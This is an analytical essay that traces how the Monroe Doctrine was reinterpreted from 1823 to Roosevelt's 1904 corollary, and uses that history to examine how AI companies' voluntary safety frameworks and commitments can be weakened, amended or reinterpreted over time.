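# How the Monroe Doctrine changed meaning, and what that suggests for voluntary AI safety commitments

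## How a one-sided promise can change meaning

The Monroe Doctrine is a United States policy towards the rest of the Americas. It began on 2 December 1823, when President James Monroe told Congress in a written message that European powers should stay out of the Americas and that the United States would stay out of Europe's affairs. No other country signed the message, and Congress never made it law. Later presidents still cited it, for very different purposes. Some used it to justify sending troops into Latin America. Others presented it as compatible with a principle they shared with Latin American governments, that no state may interfere in another's affairs. Others have used it to claim dominance over the region.

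Since 2018, companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, to hold back a model that they cannot make safe, or to keep their technology out of weapons. No law required these promises at the time, which is why people call them voluntary commitments. They have little to do with the subject of Monroe's message, but both are unilateral declarations, which are public statements of policy that an author makes alone, without a counterparty who can enforce them. The author writes the words and decides what they mean and whether to act on them. What, then, keeps the meaning fixed when the author's leaders or circumstances change?

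The other party to a contract can complain if it is broken, and courts can enforce a statute. A unilateral declaration mostly just has an audience, although courts treat some declarations as binding under particular conditions. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates several systems of AI governance on six dimensions, and it rates the voluntary commitments of leading AI companies as "failing" on four and "strained" on the other two. The companies design the commitments, define the risks, choose the tests and revise the text by themselves. The paper grants that they have a real capacity to correct themselves, but the same freedom also lets them escape good promises.

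### Warnings and promises

Monroe's message was mostly a warning to other countries about what they must not do, with a smaller promise about what the United States would not do. AI safety commitments are mostly promises that companies make about their own conduct.

This difference probably affects whether the meaning broadens or narrows. A warning that works mostly constrains other people, and burdens its author only when it has to be enforced. An author who grows stronger therefore has a reason to read an old warning more broadly. A promise about oneself constrains its author every time it applies, and is harder to keep when rivals profit from having made no such promise, so the author is tempted to read it more narrowly. On this reasoning, one would expect the Monroe Doctrine to have broadened and AI commitments to narrow, though a skilled lawyer could reinterpret either kind in either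 direction.

International relations scholars have studied how a state can make a promise about its own conduct believable. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, define a commitment as a pledge to do or not do something in the future, and call it credible if adversaries believe the state making it will uphold it. They ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, and they describe two obstacles. The "type shift" problem is that the people in charge can change, and so can the aims of those who stay. The "power shift" problem is that a state's good behaviour today is weak evidence of how it will behave once it is much stronger, when penalties that now look large may look trivial.

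Both problems apply to companies only by analogy. A new chief executive is a type shift, and a small laboratory's rise to market leader is a power shift. A company can also lose power when rivals catch up, and a restraint that was easy to keep with a comfortable lead may then start to drive customers away. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, describes this as a prisoner's dilemma in which every company may prefer that all of them be careful, yet each gains by being less careful than the rest.

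The usual remedy is to make the promise in public, so that breaking it damages the promiser's reputation. Patell and Guest point out that this damage has to exceed what an aggressive promiser would gain by breaking it. Otherwise, that promiser can make the same promise as everyone else and break it later. Changes of meaning weaken the remedy further, because an audience that would punish a broken promise may not notice when one is reinterpreted.

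### Five kinds of change

Meaning drift is change over time in what officials or managers think a declaration permits or requires, whether or not its text changes. There are at least five kinds. Suppose a map-making firm publishes one sentence: "We will not sell maps to armies."

1. A new reading of unchanged text: the firm decides that a coast guard is not an army, and sells to one.
2. An added exception: the firm leaves the sentence alone and writes "except for disaster relief" underneath.
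3. An amendment: the firm replaces "armies" with "armies at war".
4. Quiet non-use: nobody withdraws the sentence, but the firm stops mentioning it and stops checking orders against it.
5. Revival: after ten years of silence, a new director quotes the sentence as the reason for refusing an order.

A plain breach differs from the five kinds of meaning drift. In a breach, the firm sells maps to an army while everyone, including the firm, still understands the promise to forbid the sale, so critics can judge the sale against the original standard. In meaning drift, the standard changes, drops out of use, or comes back. The border between breach and drift is not always sharp. A firm that defends a breach afterwards by saying the buyer was "really" a relief agency is starting to reinterpret the promise, and the new reading will probably take hold if nobody objects. Non-use can also hide breaches,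 because a firm that no longer checks its orders may not know that it has sold to an army.

In *Beyond Continuity*, Streeck and Thelen (2005) set out a typology of the ways rules change without anyone abolishing them, which Mahoney and Thelen (2012) developed in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*. The latter opens with the example of the British House of Lords, which still exists although the early Labour Party wanted to get rid of it. Successive governments instead cut its powers, added members appointed for life and removed most of the hereditary ones.

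Three of Mahoney and Thelen's types matter most here. Layering means attaching new rules to existing ones, which alters how the old rules work. In drift and conversion, the rules stay formally the same. Drift happens when outside conditions shift and change the rules' effect, and conversion happens when people exploit the rules' ambiguity to apply them in new ways. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) illustrates drift with the US minimum wage, which loses value as prices rise unless Congress acts. It illustrates conversion with the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, which lawmakers aimed at business trusts "in restraint of trade". Corporations then persuaded federal courts that union organising restrained trade too.

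The map firm's added exception is layering. Its new reading is conversion, and so is a revival that puts the old words to a new purpose. An amendment is layering if the core of the rule survives, and displacement if a new rule replaces the old one. Quiet non-use is closest to drift, because Mahoney and Thelen treat neglect of a rule as a mark of drift, but the fit is loose because drift in their sense requires a change in the rule's surroundings. For example, if armies began to buy all their maps through private contractors, the firm's sentence would forbid less and less although nobody had changed it. "Drift" is therefore narrower than "meaning drift", which covers all five kinds of change.

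Mahoney and Thelen also predict which type of change to expect, based on whether a rule's defenders can block changes to it and how much discretion people have in interpreting and enforcing it. They expect conversion where the defenders are weak and discretion is wide. A unilateral declaration meets both conditions almost by definition, so its author should tend to reinterpret the text rather than change it. Mahoney and Thelen's theory is about institutions such as parliaments and pension schemes, so applying it to declarations is something of a stretch. The prediction looks sensible for a presidential message of 1823, which nobody can now edit, but weaker for a policy on a company's website, which the company can replace whenever its executives or directors agree.

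### What AI companies promise

A frontier model is an AI model among the most capable of its time. A safety framework is a company's published policy for testing its frontier models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and for responding to the results. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve published frameworks. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a model's release, and eight give conditions for halting its development. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the frameworks differ in how they define thresholds, how often they call for tests, and whether they provide for deleting a model or only for pausing work on it.

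Many of these policies rest on if-then commitments, which *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) explains in detail. Karnofsky helped develop the idea and is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the companies that adopted it. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay the model if they are not ready.

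In Karnofsky's worked example, the developer first names a "tripwire" capability, the ability to coach a malicious novice through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction with a substantial chance of success. The paper's notes suggest that the novice might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, and that "substantial" might mean more than 10 percent. The developer then tests the model. Nobody can run the real experiment, so the tests use easier tasks, on the reasoning that a model that fails those is unlikely to manage the hard one. Because such tests are rough, the developer can act when the results come near the tripwire. If the model reaches the tripwire, the developer may release it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from obtaining the advice. It must also store the model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, where terrorists would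 be highly unlikely to steal them. A developer that cannot do these things should not release the model or even keep it.

Almost every step needs a judgement, and under a voluntary commitment the company makes that judgement. Figures like 10 percent and $50,000 are harder to reinterpret than words like "substantial" and "moderate". Published frameworks often lack that precision. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) concludes that vague commitments make it hard to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it has kept its word.

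Karnofsky also allows for an escape clause that lets a developer stop complying if someone who is not complying is close to building a more capable model. Invoking a competitor clause like this may change a company's behaviour a great deal, but it changes the meaning of the promise only if the clause was added later. Karnofsky does not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and argues that regulation will have to follow.

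These frameworks spread through a summit in Seoul in May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Samsung and China's Zhipu, had agreed to a common set of commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each would set thresholds for intolerable risk and, "in the extreme", would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. The companies also said that their approaches might evolve, which left them free to make changes, but they promised to publish their reasons.

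The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by 7 February 2025. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six signatories without a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu. An original signatory that missed the deadline simply broke its commitment. Samsung arguably came closer to reinterpreting its commitment, by publishing a framework for AI that runs on devices.

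The Seoul definition of frontier AI can also drift, in the political scientists' sense. It covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so if a company falls behind the leaders, its models can drop out of the definition even though the wording hasn't changed.

Companies often change the wording of their commitments. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. Of 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. The companies also added 173 new commitments, so weakenings make up a little under half of all the changes. In the eight revisions that came with some explanation, companies failed to identify 64% of the changes under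 a strict test, which required them to name the commitment, or at least its general class, and give the direction of the change. Under a lenient test, which did not require the direction, the figure was 30%. On the strict test, companies failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. Language models did much of the coding and no human coded independently of Zhu, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

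One of Zhu's examples shows how an amendment can give future managers more room to interpret a promise. Google DeepMind had a threshold for models that speed up AI research, "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The next version dropped the number and the dates, comparing only with "historical rates", and the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened". Zhu's method can detect such edits, but it cannot detect reinterpretation or non-use, which leave the text unchanged. We therefore cannot tell from the data whether companies rewrite their promises more often than they reinterpret them.

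### Five questions for every case

Presidential doctrines and company policies are different enough that a comparison needs the same questions each time.

A president speaking for a state, a company acting alone and a company answering a government's request have different reasons to word a promise vaguely or exactly.

METR quotes the update clauses of all twelve frameworks, and none of the quoted clauses gives an outsider a veto over changes. At G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, an executive committee approves changes. At Microsoft, the chief responsible AI officer reviews them. The start-up Magic requires its board's approval, with input from outside advisers.

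When a one-sided promise changes meaning, the cause may be a change in leaders, in the maker's power or in the market. Several of these often change together, so it is easy to credit the wrong one. The most useful cases for telling these causes apart are those where the same leader reads a promise differently after the market shifts, or where a successor does so while conditions stay much the same.

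A new reading, non-use or revival leaves a promise's wording unchanged, while an exception or an amendment changes it. The two kinds of change require different evidence. Comparing two versions of a document can establish an amendment, but only speeches, decisions and conduct can establish a new reading.

Foreign governments, legislators, courts, employees and customers have all had some standing to object to one declaration or another. Wildeford notes that a company can leave a voluntary commitment whenever it likes and may face no consequences unless governments and the public are paying attention. Those watching also have to know that something has changed, which for a safety framework can mean comparing the old and new versions line by line.

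## What the 1823 message said and how it was first used, 1823–1894

Monroe's *Seventh Annual Message (Monroe Doctrine)* reported to Congress on the whole business of government, and the words that became the doctrine take up only a few paragraphs. One passage comes early, in an account of talks with Russia about the northwest coast of America. The others come near the end, after reports on the number of post offices, a fever at a naval station and the cost of two piers in Delaware Bay. Monroe did not give the passages a title or present them as a single policy.

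The National Archives' *Monroe Doctrine (1823)* reproduces them. They contain six statements:

1. New colonies: European powers must no longer regard the American continents as "subjects for future colonization".
2. Political systems: the United States would consider any attempt by Europe's allied monarchies to extend their system to the Americas as "dangerous to our peace and safety".
3. Independent states: if a European power tried to oppress or control an American government that the United States had recognised, Washington would take this as a sign of "an unfriendly disposition toward the United States".
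4. Existing colonies: with these "we have not interfered and shall not interfere".
5. Spain's war with its former colonies: the United States would stay neutral, unless something changed that, in its own government's judgement, made a different policy indispensable to its security.
6. Europe: US policy was still "not to interfere in the internal concerns of any of its powers".

Statements 1 to 3 are warnings about how the United States would regard an intrusion, but Monroe did not say what he would do about one. Statements 4 to 6 limit the United States, but only in its dealings with European powers and in Spain's colonial war. The promise of neutrality also has an escape clause, and the US government alone decides when that clause applies.

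### Why the United States spoke alone

In 1823 France restored King Ferdinand VII of Spain to absolute power. The US government feared that France and the Holy Alliance of Austria, Prussia and Russia would next help Spain recover its American colonies, most of which had broken away. Britain did not want that either. According to Whitridge's *The Monroe Doctrine*, British traders feared that a return of the Spanish colonial system would shut them out of South American markets.

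On 20 August 1823 the British foreign secretary, George Canning, proposed a joint declaration to Richard Rush, the US minister in London. *John Quincy Adams His Connection with the Monroe Doctrine (1823)* (Ford and Adams, 1902) reproduces Canning's five points. Britain considered it hopeless for Spain to try to recover its American colonies, and saw recognition of their independence as a question of time and circumstances. It would not obstruct a negotiated settlement between them and Spain. It did not want any of them for itself, and it would not be indifferent if another power acquired one.

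Monroe was inclined to accept, as he told Thomas Jefferson in a letter on 17 October. Jefferson and James Madison, the two former presidents he consulted, both approved. John Quincy Adams, the secretary of state, opposed it. He suspected that Canning really wanted the United States to promise publicly not to take Spanish territory, which would be a "substantial and perhaps inconvenient pledge against ourselves". Adams expected Cuba to join the Union one day, and an editor's introduction to Monroe's *Annual Message to Congress (1823)* names Texas as the other territory at stake.

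Baron Tuyll, the Russian minister in Washington, wrote that the Tsar would receive no envoys from the new American governments. His note gave Adams an alternative. Adams proposed to answer by stating US principles openly to Russia and France, which he thought more dignified than following Britain "as a cock-boat" (a ship's small rowing boat) "in the wake of the British man-of-war".

Announcing the policy alone was less risky for the United States than it looked, because Britain was likely to defend it. Adams argued on 25 November, according to Milestone Documents' *John Quincy Adams*, that Britain's economic interests would lead it to do so even without a joint announcement. The Royal Navy could then do any fighting. *The Monroe Doctrine in US-Latin American Relations* notes that Britain had made clear by 1817 that its navy would stop any European power from joining Spain's side in the colonial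 wars. The speech President Kennedy was due to give in Dallas on the day he was assassinated also credited "the strength of the British fleet and the width of the Atlantic Ocean" with keeping Europe out.

The danger had mostly passed before Monroe's message reached Congress. On 9 October the French ambassador in London, the Prince de Polignac, had assured Canning that France would not use force against the former colonies. *The Monroe Doctrine in US-Latin American Relations* holds that Monroe and Adams both knew that France was not seriously considering an attack. That is consistent with Adams's view that the Holy Alliance was about as likely to restore Spanish rule as an Andean volcano was to sink into the sea, but not with his description of Monroe on 13 November as "alarmed, far beyond anything that I could have conceived possible".

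Historians disagree about whether the doctrine was more Adams's or Monroe's. Nobody doubts that Adams originated the ban on new colonies. Ford and Charles Francis Adams, a grandson, argue in their 1902 volume that he was also the only cabinet member with a definite view on the rest, and Whitridge calls him far more the architect than Monroe. Poston (2016), in *James Monroe and the French Revolution*, objects that this leaves out Monroe's aim of announcing US support for the republican cause around the world.

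The history of one passage suggests that both views are partly right. Monroe's draft contained a strong declaration of sympathy for peoples fighting arbitrary rule in Europe, especially the Greeks. Adams, his secretary of state, objected that the United States could not appear to meddle in Europe while forbidding Europe to meddle in the Americas. Whitridge writes that Monroe struck the passage out, but the final text still describes Greek independence as "the object of our most ardent wishes". So the message combined Adams's wish to keep the United States free to act with Monroe's republicanism, and later readers could draw on either.

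### What Monroe left out

Monroe promised neither to defend the new Latin American states nor to leave them alone. He mentioned no army, fleet or ally. He did not forbid Spain to transfer a colony to another European power, although that was one of Canning's points. He also did not rule out US expansion, which he praised in his closing paragraphs for its "happiest effect" on the Union. Whitridge adds that the doctrine gave Indigenous peoples no rights. By implication, land that no European empire or independent republic had claimed was open to the United States.

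Monroe and Adams had considered saying more, but the message includes neither of two statements Adams made in November 1823. In that month's cabinet debates, he argued that the South Americans alone could decide their own condition, and that the United States had "no right to dispose of them, either alone or in conjunction with other nations". If Monroe had included that, later presidents would have found it much harder to cite him when they sent in troops. But on 30 November Adams also wrote to Rush that American affairs, north and south, "can henceforth not be excluded from the interference of the United States", which would have suited those presidents very well.

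Monroe's amendments to another despatch to Rush show the same hesitation. He proposed telling Britain that the United States had no intention of acquiring Spanish possessions, "nor shall we ever do it by force". After the cabinet discussed the amendments, the final version omitted those words but still expressed agreement with Canning's statement that Britain wanted none of the former colonies for itself. The United States was thus willing to disclaim territorial ambitions in a confidential despatch, but Monroe made no such disclaimer in public.

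These omissions help in judging later readings. In 1895 Secretary of State Richard Olney called the United States "practically sovereign" on the continent, and in 1904 President Theodore Roosevelt claimed a right to police its neighbours. Neither claim contradicts the six statements, none of which covers US conduct towards independent Latin American states. But both are hard to reconcile with Monroe's reasoning. He objected to European control because the new states were free and independent, and a country policed by the United States is less free and independent. The omissions can also support restraint. Clark (1930), in *The Clark Memorandum on the Monroe Doctrine*, observed that Monroe's terms concern relations between Europe and the Americas. On that view, a president who wants to intervene in Latin America needs a justification other than Monroe's message.

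The promises to Europe are easier to contradict. For example, Secretary of State Hamilton Fish threatened to recognise rebels in Spanish Cuba to make Spain pass a law gradually abolishing slavery, which it did in 1870. The cause was good, but Monroe had said the United States would not interfere with existing colonies.

### Latin American governments ask what it means

In July 1824 Colombia, alarmed by rumours of French intervention, asked the United States for an alliance. *Henry Clay and the Poinsett Pledge Controversy of 1826* (Campbell 1972) describes Adams's reply, which was that the president and Congress would take the necessary action if a crisis came, but there would be no alliance. The United States would also need an understanding with European powers that shared its principles before it acted at all, and this must have meant mainly Britain. So about eight months after the message,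 Adams, the man most responsible for it, had told the first government to rely on it that US help would depend on Congress and a foreign navy.

The Latin American governments kept asking, and in November 1825 Mexico and Colombia invited the United States to a congress of American states in Panama. Adams, by then president, had come to think that the United States should lead in the hemisphere, and his secretary of state, Henry Clay, accepted the invitation. Campbell cites an earlier historian, Dexter Perkins, who thought Clay should have made clear at once that the United States was not offering an alliance.

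Some members of Congress worried that the administration had already promised too much. Joel Poinsett, the US minister in Mexico, had referred in a letter home to a "pledge" by the United States. In March 1826 the House of Representatives asked Adams whether the country had given Mexico or South America any pledge to prevent foreign interference with their independence or form of government, and if so, when and how. Little more than two years after Monroe's message, legislators could not tell from its wording whether their own country had made a commitment. One congressman proposed that the delegates to Panama should have no authority even to discuss an alliance. The United States sent its delegates too late to take part.

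### Twenty quiet years, then Polk

For about two decades the message had almost no effect on policy. Doyle (2025) notes in *The New Monroe Doctrine and the Retreat of European Empires After 1865* that the United States did nothing when Spain tried to reconquer Mexico in 1829, or when Britain took the Argentine-claimed Falkland Islands in 1833. It also did not invoke the message against British and French intervention in the Río de la Plata in the 1830s and 1840s.

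The United States quietly left Monroe's warning unused in this period, but these incidents were not exactly breaches. Monroe had never promised to respond to an intrusion, and Britain had an older claim to the Falklands, so it could deny that it was founding a new colony. Still, a warning loses value each time someone ignores it without consequence, and Latin American governments could see that this one offered them little protection.

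President James K. Polk revived the doctrine on 2 December 1845, when he wanted Texas, Oregon and California. He repeated the ban on new European colonies but applied it to "any part of the North American continent", whereas Monroe had spoken of both continents. According to Whitridge, Polk did not expressly give up South America but had no real interest in it, and was indifferent to British control of the Falklands.

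Within that smaller area, Polk claimed more than Monroe had. France's leading minister, François Guizot, had argued that the balance of power applied in the Americas as it did in Europe, and Britain and France had considered guaranteeing Texas's independence. Polk replied that Europe had no say in whether an independent American state joined the United States. Monroe's objection to European powers "controlling in any other manner" the destiny of American states gave him some support, but Polk was turning a warning against conquest into a warning not to get in the way of US expansion.

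Monroe had assumed that nobody could believe that "our southern brethren, if left to themselves, would adopt" European rule. But in 1848 the authorities of Yucatán, a Mexican state in the middle of a civil war, offered sovereignty over it to the United States in return for protection, and made the same offer to Britain and Spain. Polk told Congress that it would be dangerous to let a European power have Yucatán, which in effect meant that European powers must stay out even if invited. None of the three countries accepted the offer.

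John C. Calhoun, who had sat in Monroe's cabinet, objected that the declarations of 1823 were never meant as settled policy. He preferred to judge each case on its circumstances and to avoid "formulas which might be turned against you". Sam Houston, a senator from Texas, disagreed in the same year that Calhoun objected. In *The Writings of Sam Houston, Volume V*, he called Monroe's principle "an axiom of government" and cited a despatch that Clay had sent to Colombia's minister in 1825 as proof that the government had long accepted it. Calhoun, who had taken part in the original discussions, thus gave the message less authority than Houston, who came to it later and wanted to use it.

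Houston still called it a "principle". Politicians began attaching Monroe's name to a "doctrine" only around 1850, and in 1853 Senator Stephen Douglas said that the title was recent. Douglas also complained that the Oregon Treaty of 1846, which President Polk had agreed to, violated the doctrine because it left Britain free to found colonies north of the 49th parallel.

### Mexico and the republican reading

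The most serious challenge came during the US Civil War. Spain annexed the Dominican Republic in 1861, and later that year France, Spain and Britain agreed to send forces to Mexico to collect debts. Napoleon III of France went much further than his partners. He set out to overthrow Benito Juárez's republican government, and in 1864 he installed an Austrian archduke, Maximilian, as emperor. A European monarchy had imposed its political system on an American republic, which was very close to what Monroe had warned against.

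Sources disagree on whether the United States invoked the doctrine against France. The National Archives page states that it did, in 1865, when it put diplomatic and military pressure on France. Whitridge finds that Secretary of State William Seward never named the doctrine in any of his correspondence on the subject, and *The Monroe Doctrine in US-Latin American Relations* agrees that the government never explicitly called the French intervention a violation. Doyle largely resolves the disagreement by showing that the loud appeals to the doctrine came from Congress and the public, not the State Department. Seward and President Lincoln kept quiet because they feared that a confrontation would push France into an alliance with the Confederacy.

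In April 1864 Representative Henry Winter Davis introduced a resolution that the United States would not recognise a European-backed monarchy built on the ruins of an American republic. The Republican Party endorsed it in its election platform two months later. That year the poet and editor William Cullen Bryant told a New York audience that Americans had made themselves "a sort of police of this New World", forty years before Roosevelt claimed a police power for the government. In January 1866 the Chilean politician Benjamín Vicuña Mackenna, whose country was at war with Spain, told a cheering crowd in New York that Chile was defending "a Monroe Doctrine of our own".

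Doyle argues that all this changed the doctrine from a warning against colonisation into a claim that the whole hemisphere should be a home for republics, with no room for monarchy or slavery. The republican part of that claim was less new than Doyle suggests, since Monroe had already contrasted the American political system with the European one, and Poston thinks republicanism was Monroe's main purpose all along. But the opposition to slavery was new. Monroe did not criticise slavery in the passages on Europe, and he governed a country in which it was legal.

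France withdrew its troops in 1867. Doyle gives US military strength much of the credit but allows that the European powers had many reasons for retreating. Seward embraced the name only after the French had left, declaring in 1868 that the Monroe Doctrine had gone from a theory to "an irreversible fact". Two years later President Ulysses Grant's administration filled one of the gaps in the 1823 text by announcing that no territory in the Americas could pass to a European power. Grant also cited the doctrine in his failed attempt to annex the Dominican Republic.

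### Why eighteen presidents changed so little

Eighteen people held the presidency between Monroe's departure in 1825 and the end of 1894. Polk and Grant added their own claims to the doctrine, and Congress and the press read it more boldly in the 1860s, but no president in this period turned it into a standing right to run the affairs of independent Latin American states. This suggests that new leaders alone are not enough to change what a declaration means.

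The most likely explanation is that the United States had neither the means nor much reason to claim more. Whitridge judges that until the end of the century the country could not have defended any South American country from invasion, so a broader reading would have invited challenges it could not meet. Britain's navy already kept most rivals away at no cost to the United States. The land US politicians wanted was nearby, in Texas, Oregon and northern Mexico, and Polk's version covered it.

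Polk is the best evidence that leaders matter, because he took office with a programme of expansion and then looked for a text to support it. But Texas and Oregon were active disputes in 1845, and another president might also have used Monroe's message, so we can't separate Polk's influence from that of the circumstances.

Seward's case is easier to interpret, because he ran foreign policy from 1861 to 1869 and only the circumstances changed. He avoided confronting France during the Civil War. Once the Union had won and had a huge army, the government pressed France to leave Mexico, though Seward still did not name the doctrine in his correspondence about Mexico. His conduct changed as his country's power grew, and his public language changed later.

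The record also qualifies Mahoney and Thelen's prediction that people will reinterpret a rule when its defenders are weak and discretion is wide. Both conditions held from the start, since presidents could read "unfriendly disposition" almost as they pleased and no Latin American government could stop them. Yet for seventy years most presidents did not reinterpret the message, which suggests that room to reinterpret a declaration matters little until its author has something to gain from doing so. By the early 1890s the United States had something to gain. Its western lands were largely settled, its economy was booming, its businesses wanted trade with Latin America, and its politicians were watching European empires divide up Africa.

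## The doctrine as a licence to intervene, 1895–1928

Britain and Venezuela had disagreed for about half a century over the border between Venezuela and the colony of British Guiana, now Guyana. Venezuela wanted an arbitrator to decide the whole dispute, but Britain would arbitrate only over land west of a line it had drawn itself.

For most of that time the United States offered help but avoided taking sides, as the diplomatic letters collected in *Guyana's Western Border* show. In 1882 Secretary of State Frederick Frelinghuysen wrote that his government "does not seek to put itself forward as their arbiter". In 1886 Thomas Bayard, secretary of state in Grover Cleveland's first term, described the US position as one of "friendly neutrality" and offered to arbitrate only if both countries agreed, but Britain declined.

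Cleveland returned to the presidency in 1893, and Richard Olney became secretary of state in June 1895. On 20 July Olney sent Bayard, the US ambassador in London, a long despatch that came close to an ultimatum. Bayard was to read it to Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister and foreign secretary.

Olney started from the narrow rule that no European power may forcibly deprive an American state of self-government. A boundary settles who governs the land on each side, so Britain would break the rule if it took Venezuelan land. Monroe had promised to leave existing colonies alone, but Olney took this to mean colonies "with their limits as then existing", so under the doctrine Britain could not enlarge an old colony or found a new one. He admitted he did not know whether Britain was taking Venezuelan land. But he argued that a right to resist a seizure would be useless without a right to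 find out whether one was happening, so the United States could insist on arbitration.

He had some grounds for suspicion. Alvey Adee, a State Department official, pointed out that the British government's yearbook gave the colony's area as 76,000 square miles in 1885 and about 109,000 in 1886, though both editions carried the same map. The weak part of the argument is its last step, where Olney took Monroe's statement of what the United States would regard as unfriendly and derived from it a power to tell two other countries how to settle a dispute.

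In the most famous passage of *The Olney Corollary*, Olney explained why the United States could make such a demand. He wrote that the country was "practically sovereign on this continent" and that its word was law on any subject in which it chose to intervene. He attributed this power to its "infinite resources combined with its isolated position", which made it practically invulnerable, rather than to wisdom or justice.

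Yet Olney also said that the doctrine created no general protectorate, that European powers could still punish an American state for breaking its international obligations, and that the United States could not interfere in any American state's internal affairs. Within ten years, President Theodore Roosevelt claimed a right to interfere in those affairs.

### Salisbury's objection and the outcome

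Salisbury first consulted the Law Officers, the British government's lawyers. On 12 October they advised him that Olney had stretched the doctrine "far beyond" the cases that even Americans thought it covered, and suggested citing US conduct since 1823 that contradicted Olney.

Salisbury replied on 26 November with two despatches. In the one about the doctrine, he took Monroe to have warned Europe only against founding new colonies and against controlling the independent states. He argued that Britain was doing neither, because it was settling the boundary of a colony it had held since before Venezuela existed. He wrote that nothing in Monroe's language suggested that Monroe had thought of claiming "this novel prerogative" of imposing arbitration. Salisbury also denied that the doctrine was international law, which needs the consent of other nations. He said the United States could defend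 its interests in any dispute, but could not assume that it had an interest in every dispute in the western hemisphere.

The other despatch, which the US government published as *Lord Salisbury to Sir Julian Pauncefote*, deals with the boundary itself. Salisbury argued that Britain had inherited its claim from the Dutch, that the dispute began only after 1840, and that Britain had offered Venezuela generous terms.

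Salisbury's reading of the 1823 text was clearly better than Olney's, since Monroe did not mention arbitration. Olney had the stronger argument on one point, because a country can acquire land by moving an existing border as well as by claiming new territory. The original meaning also suited Salisbury because it required less of Britain than Olney's did. In February 1896 the New Zealand Herald reported that he had "strongly supported the original Monroe doctrine" in a speech. Britain had never accepted the doctrine as law, but its prime minister was now defending the original version against the United States.

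In December 1895 Cleveland asked Congress to pay for a US commission to decide the boundary between Venezuela and British Guiana, and implied that war might follow if Britain ignored the result. Salisbury agreed to supply the commission with information, and in 1897 Britain signed a treaty to arbitrate. On 3 October 1899 the arbitrators awarded Britain most of the disputed land. Britain had therefore accepted the US demand for arbitration and kept most of what it wanted, while Venezuela, the country the United States was supposedly protecting, fared worst.

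The case is still open. Guyana's Ministry of Foreign Affairs maintains in *127th Anniversary of the Arbitral Award of 3 October 1899* (2026) that Venezuela accepted the boundary for more than six decades before declaring the award void in 1962. The Jamaica Observer's *Guyana reaffirms confidence in International Court of Justice* (2026) reports that the court finished its hearings on 11 May 2026 and was expected to rule early in 2027. Silva's *Venezuela Again Rejects Guyana Border Court* (2026) reports that the court had not ruled by 21 November and that Venezuela's acting president said the country would not accept the court's role.

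### The blockade of Venezuela and Roosevelt's police power

In December 1902 Britain, Germany and Italy blockaded Venezuela's ports. President Cipriano Castro had refused to pay foreign debts and to compensate Europeans for losses in a recent civil war.

Roosevelt did not at first treat the blockade as a violation of the doctrine. In his annual message of December 1901 he had told Congress that the United States did not "guarantee any state against punishment if it misconducts itself", provided that no outside power took territory as the punishment. Olney had held much the same view. But the blockade alarmed the US public. According to the National Archives' *Milestone Documents*, many Americans feared European intervention would weaken their country's traditional dominance in the region.

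The blockade ended in February 1903, when the parties agreed to send their claims to arbitration. On 22 February 1904 the arbitrators at The Hague ruled that the blockading powers were entitled to be paid before other creditors, including American ones. The ruling gave every government with unpaid claims a reason to send warships. The United States had also just acquired the right to build a canal across Panama, so a European naval base in the Caribbean would now be a greater threat to it.

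Argentina's foreign minister, Luis María Drago, had proposed that no country should collect public debts by force. Roosevelt gave a different answer in his annual message of 6 December 1904. Like Monroe's paragraphs, his answer takes up a small part of a long report.

Roosevelt wrote that "chronic wrongdoing", or an inability to keep order, might eventually require "intervention by some civilized nation". In the western hemisphere, he argued, the Monroe Doctrine might force the United States, "however reluctantly", to exercise "an international police power". He said that a country that kept order and paid its debts had nothing to fear, and that the United States would intervene only as a last resort, if a neighbour's failings had violated US rights or "invited foreign aggression". Historians call this claim the Roosevelt Corollary because Roosevelt presented it as following from Monroe's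 policy.

### The argument and its new premise

Roosevelt set out his reasoning more fully on 11 August 1905, in a speech that appears in the American Presidency Project's *Remarks in Chautauqua, New York* (1905). It runs roughly as follows:

1. No power from outside the Americas may occupy territory there, even temporarily.
2. If an American republic does not pay its debts, European creditors will sooner or later seize its customs houses, where governments collected much of their revenue.
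3. The United States will not go to war to help a republic avoid paying a just debt.
4. A country that claims a right must accept the responsibility that comes with it.
5. Therefore the United States must arrange for the debts to be paid, and may have to take over the customs houses itself.

The ban on occupation comes from Monroe, although he was thinking of conquest and lasting control rather than a few months' control of a customs house. The claim about creditors is a prediction that the events of 1902 had made more plausible. The police power depends on a new premise, which Monroe never stated, that keeping Europe out made the United States responsible for how its neighbours behaved.

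Salisbury had noticed the connection nine years earlier, when he wrote that a US protectorate over Latin America would have brought accountability for those countries' conduct, "and consequently the responsibility of controlling it". He took this as a reason to think that Monroe had never wanted a protectorate, whereas Roosevelt accepted the responsibility and claimed the control too.

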